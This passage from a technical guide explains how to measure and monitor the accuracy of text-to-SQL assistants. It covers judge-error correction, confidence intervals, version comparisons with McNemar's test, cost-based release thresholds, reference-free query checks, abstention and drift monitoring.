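On the contested queries, GPT-5.4-mini had s = 5% and u = 36%. With those rates, an assistant that improves from 80% to 90% would appear to go from 83.2% to 89.1%, a gain of about six points instead of ten. With GPT-4o-mini's rates of 77% and 14%, the same improvement would appear as a gain of less than one point. A team can correct its score by solving the formula for a, which gives a = (m − u) / (1 − s − u), and using the rates from its own random sample. The correction is unreliable when s and u add up to nearly 1, because a small error in either rate then changes the result greatly.

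When wrong answers are rare, each rejection needs a separate check. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right and the judge rejects 5% of those. That makes about 48 false alarms and at most 50 real errors caught, so about half or more of the rejected answers are correct. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme example from a tool that looks for bugs in database software by running pairs of equivalent queries and reporting any difference in their results. When a model judge replaced the formal proof that each pair was equivalent, the first 20 bug reports were all false.

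The validation applies only to the combination of model, prompt and database that the team tested. Liu and colleagues repeat it whenever the schema or the model version changes. Some providers update a model without changing its name, so it is safer to also rerun the judge on the saved answers before every important test. The human verdicts can be reused as long as the data and definitions stay the same, and rerunning the judge on 200 answers costs $6 at $30 per 1,000 queries.

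Pei and colleagues switch to a new judge model only if it agrees more closely with the experts on all four of their measures, and they label every score with the judge's version. A team that switches should also have the new judge regrade the answers from the tool's previous version. Otherwise, a higher score may only mean the new judge is more lenient.

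## Deciding on release and checking answers in use

An assistant that gets 40 of 50 held-out questions right scores 80%. Whether that is good enough for release depends on how precise the score is, which questions the assistant got wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do. After release, users ask new questions, and the team has to check the answers without gold queries.

### How precise a score is

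The 50 questions are a sample of what users might ask, and another 50 would probably give a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval is a range of true accuracies that are compatible with the result. If p is the measured accuracy, n the number of questions and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the range is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 40 right answers out of 50, the range is (0.8 + 0.038 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or about 67% to 89%. For 400 out of 500, it is about 76% to 83%. With ten times as many questions, the range is only about three times narrower.

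The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on small tests. If an assistant gets all 50 questions right, the formula gives a range of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which the free Python library SciPy can calculate.

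Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, but rephrasings of the same question are not. For example, if a test has 50 questions in four phrasings each and the assistant gets 160 of the 200 items right, treating the items as independent gives a range of 74% to 85%. If all phrasings of a question always passed or failed together, the 200 items would count as only 50 independent ones, and the range would be 67% to 89%. In general, with m phrasings per question and a correlation of ρ between their scores, n items count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 items count as about 80.

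In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large on a test that contains the same 250 math problems in ten languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates an interval for paraphrased questions by resampling whole questions with all their phrasings. On a small test, it is simpler to count each question once, marking it right only if the tool answers every phrasing correctly, and use the Wilson interval.

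### Why each question needs several runs

An assistant that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) compares two runs of nearly the same system on 401 database tasks, with one small software fix between them. The scores were 60.3% and 57.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 94 answers changed between correct and incorrect, 52 in one direction and 42 in the other. Both runs used temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that rounding errors in the model's arithmetic vary with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling.

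A system's average score usually varies less between runs than its result on a single question. When Sullutrone and colleagues ran identical prompts twice on their benchmark of ambiguous questions, no system's average score changed by more than 2.4 points on either dataset. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), most queries got the same score in all five runs, but a few alternated between completely right and completely wrong.

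Suppose a team runs 200 questions five times each. The assistant gets 150 right every time, 20 wrong every time, and 30 right about half the time. Its average accuracy is 82.5%, but it gets only 75% of the questions right every time. The team should report both figures. Consistency alone doesn't show that answers are correct, because the answers to the 20 questions it always gets wrong are 100% consistent by the measure in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026).

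Repeated runs also make the average score more precise. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second run reduces the variance of the score by a third and four runs halve it. Extra runs can remove at most two-thirds of the variance here, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Five runs of 200 questions are therefore much less informative than 1,000 different questions. The team should average the runs for each question and treat the 200 averages as the scores. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles repeated runs and comparisons between models.

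### Comparing two versions

A team tests an old and a new version of its assistant on the same 200 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 142 | 8 |
| **Old version wrong** | 18 | 32 |

Accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. To check whether chance could explain the gain, the team can use McNemar's exact test, which considers only the 26 questions on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each of those changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The probability of eight or fewer breaks is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(26, k) for k from 0 to 8, divided by 2²⁶, which is 2,533,987 / 67,108,864 = 0.038. The two-sided p-value also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, so it is twice that, about 0.076.

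Two equally good versions would therefore produce a split this uneven about once in 13 comparisons. The result favors the new version, but its p-value of about 0.08 is above the conventional limit of 0.05. Ten fixes and no breaks would give the same five-point gain with a p-value of 0.002, because all ten changes would favor the new version.

Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided form of the test, which checks only whether a new version is worse. With 18 breaks and eight fixes, the p-value would be 0.038, low enough to raise an alarm. The one-sided test suits a change meant only to save money, such as switching to a cheaper model. The team should choose between the one-sided and two-sided tests before it sees the results.

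A test with 200 questions can miss smaller changes. If 13% of verdicts change, as here, the standard error of the difference between two equally good versions is √(0.13/200), or 2.5 points. Detecting a true gain of two points four times out of five would take about 2,500 questions. Averaging several runs per question also helps. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated that two typical models have to differ by 11 points on a 164-question programming test to be distinguishable when their scores are treated as coming from different questions. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to eight points, and averaging several runs as well reduces it to between two and four.

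Someone should read the eight newly broken answers whatever the p-value. The test counts them all equally, but they may share a cause, such as a new instruction that makes the assistant exclude refunds everywhere. They may also include the one figure the finance team looks up every week. Rerunning each of the eight questions several times on both versions shows which answers are broken and which just vary from run to run. If the questions come from the held-out set, that set can no longer serve as held-out data once someone uses them to fix the assistant.

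### Setting the threshold from the cost of a mistake

A tool's overall accuracy can hide a weak area. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on 800 BIRD questions. The model got 45% right overall, but only 28% of those that needed arithmetic, such as ratios and percentages. The number of joins made little difference, so a team that sorted its questions only by joins would have missed the problem.

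Scores for small groups of questions are imprecise. If an assistant gets 10 of 12 questions about trends right, its true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. The team therefore needs more test questions in the groups where mistakes have serious consequences.

Suppose a right answer saves g dollars of an analyst's time and a wrong one costs c dollars. An assistant with accuracy a is worth using if a × g is greater than (1 − a) × c, which means that a must be greater than c / (c + g). A company might expect these figures for a month:

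| | Everyday lookups | Revenue figures for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Saved by each right answer | $20 | $20 |
| Cost of each wrong answer | $80 | $2,000 |
| Total savings | $17,100 | $1,600 |
| Total cost of wrong answers | $3,600 | $40,000 |
| Accuracy needed to break even | 80% | 99% |

The company would lose money by releasing the assistant for both uses, even though its overall accuracy is 93.5%. If it released the assistant only for lookups, it would gain $13,500 a month. The costs are guesses, and users will notice some of the mistakes before acting on them, which lowers c. Even so, rough guesses are better than choosing 90% because it is a round number.

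To be reasonably sure of meeting a threshold, the team should require the lower end of the interval to be above it. With 200 questions and a threshold of 80%, the assistant has to answer at least 172 (86%) correctly. For the board's revenue figures, it would have to answer about 380 questions without a single mistake. Few companies have that many suitable questions, so it is more practical to have an analyst check those answers or to direct users to an approved report.

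### Checking an answer without a gold query

The easiest signals to collect from live answers are the weakest. Richardson measured how well several signals separate right queries from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Checking whether the query ran and returned rows scored 50%, the same as guessing. Agreement among eight queries generated for the same question scored 61–68%, depending on how he measured it. The model often repeats the same mistake in every query, so the queries agree with each other but are all wrong.

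A separate model that reads the question and the query did better, at 72–78%, and combining models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave 82%. Asking the assistant to review its own work was much less useful. GPT-4o-mini reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of its revised queries, of which only 47% were right.

Alrashed and colleagues at Google developed two more structured checks. Both need only the question, the generated query and the schema, so they work without access to the company's data. They use a fresh copy of a language model that isn't given the assistant's reasoning, because a model that reviews its own reasoning tends to miss the same mistake again.

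**Round-trip critique** translates the query back into a question:

1. The model reads the SQL and writes the question that it answers.
2. A model compares this question with the user's original one.
3. If the meaning has changed, the check rejects the query.

If a user asks "how many customers ordered in each region?" and the assistant uses `COUNT(*)`, the translation should be "how many orders did customers place in each region?" The mistake is much easier to see by comparing the two English questions than by reading the SQL. A loose translation, such as "how many customers placed orders?", would hide it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this idea in GBV-SQL, a system in which one component translates each query back into English and checks its logic against the question.

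**Synthetic execution** resembles a unit test, which programmers use to check a small piece of code with a known answer:

1. The model invents a small database that fits the schema.
2. It works out from the rows what the answer to the user's question should be.
3. The check runs the generated query on the same rows.
4. If the two answers differ, it rejects the query.

In the invented data, Ana has two orders and Ben has one, so the answer for the North should be two customers, but the `COUNT(*)` query returns 3. If the model invents data in which every customer has one order, the faulty query passes. The model can also miscalculate the expected answer and reject a correct query.

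The methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a state-of-the-art SQL generator, more than standard error detectors did. Neither method can catch a mistake that the schema doesn't reveal. If the company excludes refunds from revenue but the model hasn't been given that rule, a query that includes refunds will still be translated as "total revenue", and the expected answer on the invented data will include refunds too. The checks therefore need the semantic layer as much as the assistant does.

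### Declining to answer

If a check flags an answer, the assistant can abstain, which means declining to answer and suggesting that the user rephrase the question or ask an analyst. Abstention prevents some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones, so its value depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that the check flags.

Suppose an assistant with 80% accuracy gets 1,000 questions, and its check flags 64% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The 10% is an assumption, and each company has to measure the rate on its own answers:

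| | Shown to the user | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 72 | 128 |
| **Total** | **792** | **208** |

The assistant now answers 792 questions, 90.9% of them correctly. At the costs for everyday lookups, withholding 80 right answers loses $1,600 in savings, and withholding 128 wrong ones avoids $10,240 in damage.

The false-alarm rate mainly affects how many questions the assistant answers. If the rate were 30% instead of 10%, the assistant would answer 632 questions and get 88.6% of them right. Users would probably lose patience with an assistant that declined more than a third of their questions.

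When wrong answers are rare, most of the answers the check withholds are right, as with a model judge's rejections. If the assistant's accuracy is 95%, the same check withholds 95 right answers to stop 32 wrong ones, and accuracy among the answers shown rises to 97.9%. That may be worthwhile for figures that go to the board, but annoying for everything else.

A team testing an assistant that can decline to answer should report the shares of questions it answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines. Counting refusals as wrong answers would hide the benefit of declining, because a refusal is not interchangeable with a query that runs but returns a wrong result, as *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out. If the team left refusals out, an assistant could reach 100% accuracy by answering only the easiest question.

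Abstention can't make a weak assistant reliable. GPT-4o-mini got 45% of Richardson's questions right. When he set a target of at most 30% errors, it could answer only 27% of the questions with the best combination of signals, and 24% of those answers were wrong. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) reports that on unfamiliar databases, abstention caught many errors but also discarded many correct queries.

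Richardson trained small models to recognize wrong queries. They did about as well as GPT-4o on databases from their training, but much worse on new ones. A company that always uses the same database might therefore be able to train a cheap model to check queries, using several thousand graded answers from its own data. The model would need retraining after large changes to the schema.

Some methods guarantee a maximum error rate, such as wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions on average, by using a set of graded answers to choose the confidence threshold. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested this guarantee with four models trained for SQL. The assistant generated 50 queries per question, grouped those with the same result, and answered only if the largest group was big enough. Answers were graded by comparing results on a single database, as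 in most benchmarks. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two of the models, they found wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of the questions, about twice the guaranteed limit. The method's mathematics was sound, but the grades used to set the threshold had counted many wrong answers as right.

### Scoring live queries without references

Arif and Singh proposed a system called STEF in April 2026 that gives every live query a score from 0 to 100. It receives the user's question, the assistant's own expanded version of the question, the SQL and a list of local rules. A language model compares what the question asks for with what the SQL does, and STEF combines three ratings:

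- **Filters:** 5 points if the query applies every required filter, 4 if it also adds others, 3 if some are missing or wrong, and 0 if it applies none.
- **Verdict:** 5 points for "Correct", 3 for "Likely Correct", 2 for "Potentially Incorrect" and 0 for "Incorrect".
- **Confidence:** a multiplier of 1 if the judge reports a confidence of at least 0.85, 0.8 if it is at least 0.65, and 0.5 below that.

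The score is (filters + verdict) / 10 × 100 × confidence. An extra filter does not lower the score if the local rules allow it. Scores below 50 require immediate review, and scores from 50 to 75 require review by a person.

Suppose a user asks how many customers in the North ordered last quarter, and the query has the right filters but counts orders instead of customers. If the judge marks it "Incorrect" with a confidence of 1, it scores (5 + 0) / 10 × 100 × 1 = 50, which STEF labels "Marginal" instead of "Poor". A correct query gets the same score if the judge's confidence is 0.5, since (5 + 5) / 10 × 100 × 0.5 = 50. The verdict and the confidence are more useful separately than combined in one number.

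STEF doesn't use the schema or run the query. The judge has to assume that every table and column in the SQL exists, so it can't detect that the assistant used an outdated copy of the customers table. The judge also relies partly on the assistant's expanded question. If the assistant has already misinterpreted "last quarter" there, the judge may accept that interpretation as what the user meant. Under another rule, the judge ignores an unrequested row limit of 1,000 or more, so it could approve an export that includes only the first 1,000 of 5,000 rows.

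Arif and Singh report mean scores of 82.1 to 91.3 for three assistants, but they don't report how well the scores agree with people's verdicts. A mean score of 87 therefore doesn't show that 87% of the answers are right. A sudden drop in scores is still a reason to investigate, and low scores can help reviewers choose what to read first.

To estimate accuracy in use, people have to grade a random sample of live answers. If the assistant sometimes abstains, the sample should come from the answers that users saw. In the example with 792 such answers, 9% are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about nine mistakes. Two reviewers would need about 20 hours in total to grade the sample.

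### Watching for changes after release

An assistant can get worse even if nobody changes it. Redgate's *How to automate Fabric data agent testing with promptfoo and GitHub Actions* lists several causes for Microsoft's data agent: someone renames a column, restructures a table or edits the descriptions in the semantic model, or Microsoft updates or retires the language model. The guide shows how to run a set of test questions automatically whenever someone changes the agent's files. Microsoft's updates don't change those files, so the team should also run the tests on a schedule, such as every night.

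After any change to the model, the schema or the business definitions, the team should rerun the whole test set. Databricks lets Genie's editors rerun only selected questions from an earlier test, which is convenient while working on a fix. But rerunning only the failures can't reveal answers that the change broke. Some failures will also pass the second time by chance, so the fix will look better than it is.

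Before changing a schema, a company can load the same data into the old and new versions and ask the tool the same questions on both. *Same Data, Different Schemas* compares models this way. The answers should be identical, so any difference needs an explanation. The comparison doesn't require gold queries.

A feature that a team rejected earlier may also be worth testing again when the model changes. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, extra software for finding relevant information raised accuracy by 14 points with GPT-5.6 and 15 points with Claude Sonnet 5, but made no clear difference with two smaller models.

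Scores are comparable only if the grading stays the same. On 13 October 2026, Snowflake moved tests without a fixed judge version from a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4 to one that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default. It recommends fixing the version for scheduled tests and upgrading deliberately. It also advises running the same test several times to learn the normal range of scores before setting an automatic threshold. If the normal range is 78% to 84%, an alarm at 80% will go off regularly when nothing is wrong. If the account that runs the test can't access the judge model, every score is 0 and there is no helpful error message, so a result of all zeros may only be a permissions problem.

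Relative dates such as "last quarter" cause false alarms too, so Snowflake recommends naming the quarter in test questions. The team should keep a few questions with relative dates in a separate group, since users will type them.

Trusted reports are another source of correct answers. Once the finance department has published fourth-quarter revenue, a scheduled test can ask the assistant for the same figure and compare the two. In Redgate's example, the total is about $4.2 million. The test should extract the number and allow only a small difference, because a search for the text "4.2" would also accept 4.2 billion. If the figures don't match, someone needs to be told, even though the report may be the one that is out of date.

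When users or reviewers find a wrong answer, the team should add the question and a checked gold query to the tuning set, fix the cause, and confirm in every later run that the problem hasn't returned. New questions for the held-out set should come from a random sample of recent logs. Adding known failures would make that set harder than real use at first, and too easy once the team had fixed them.
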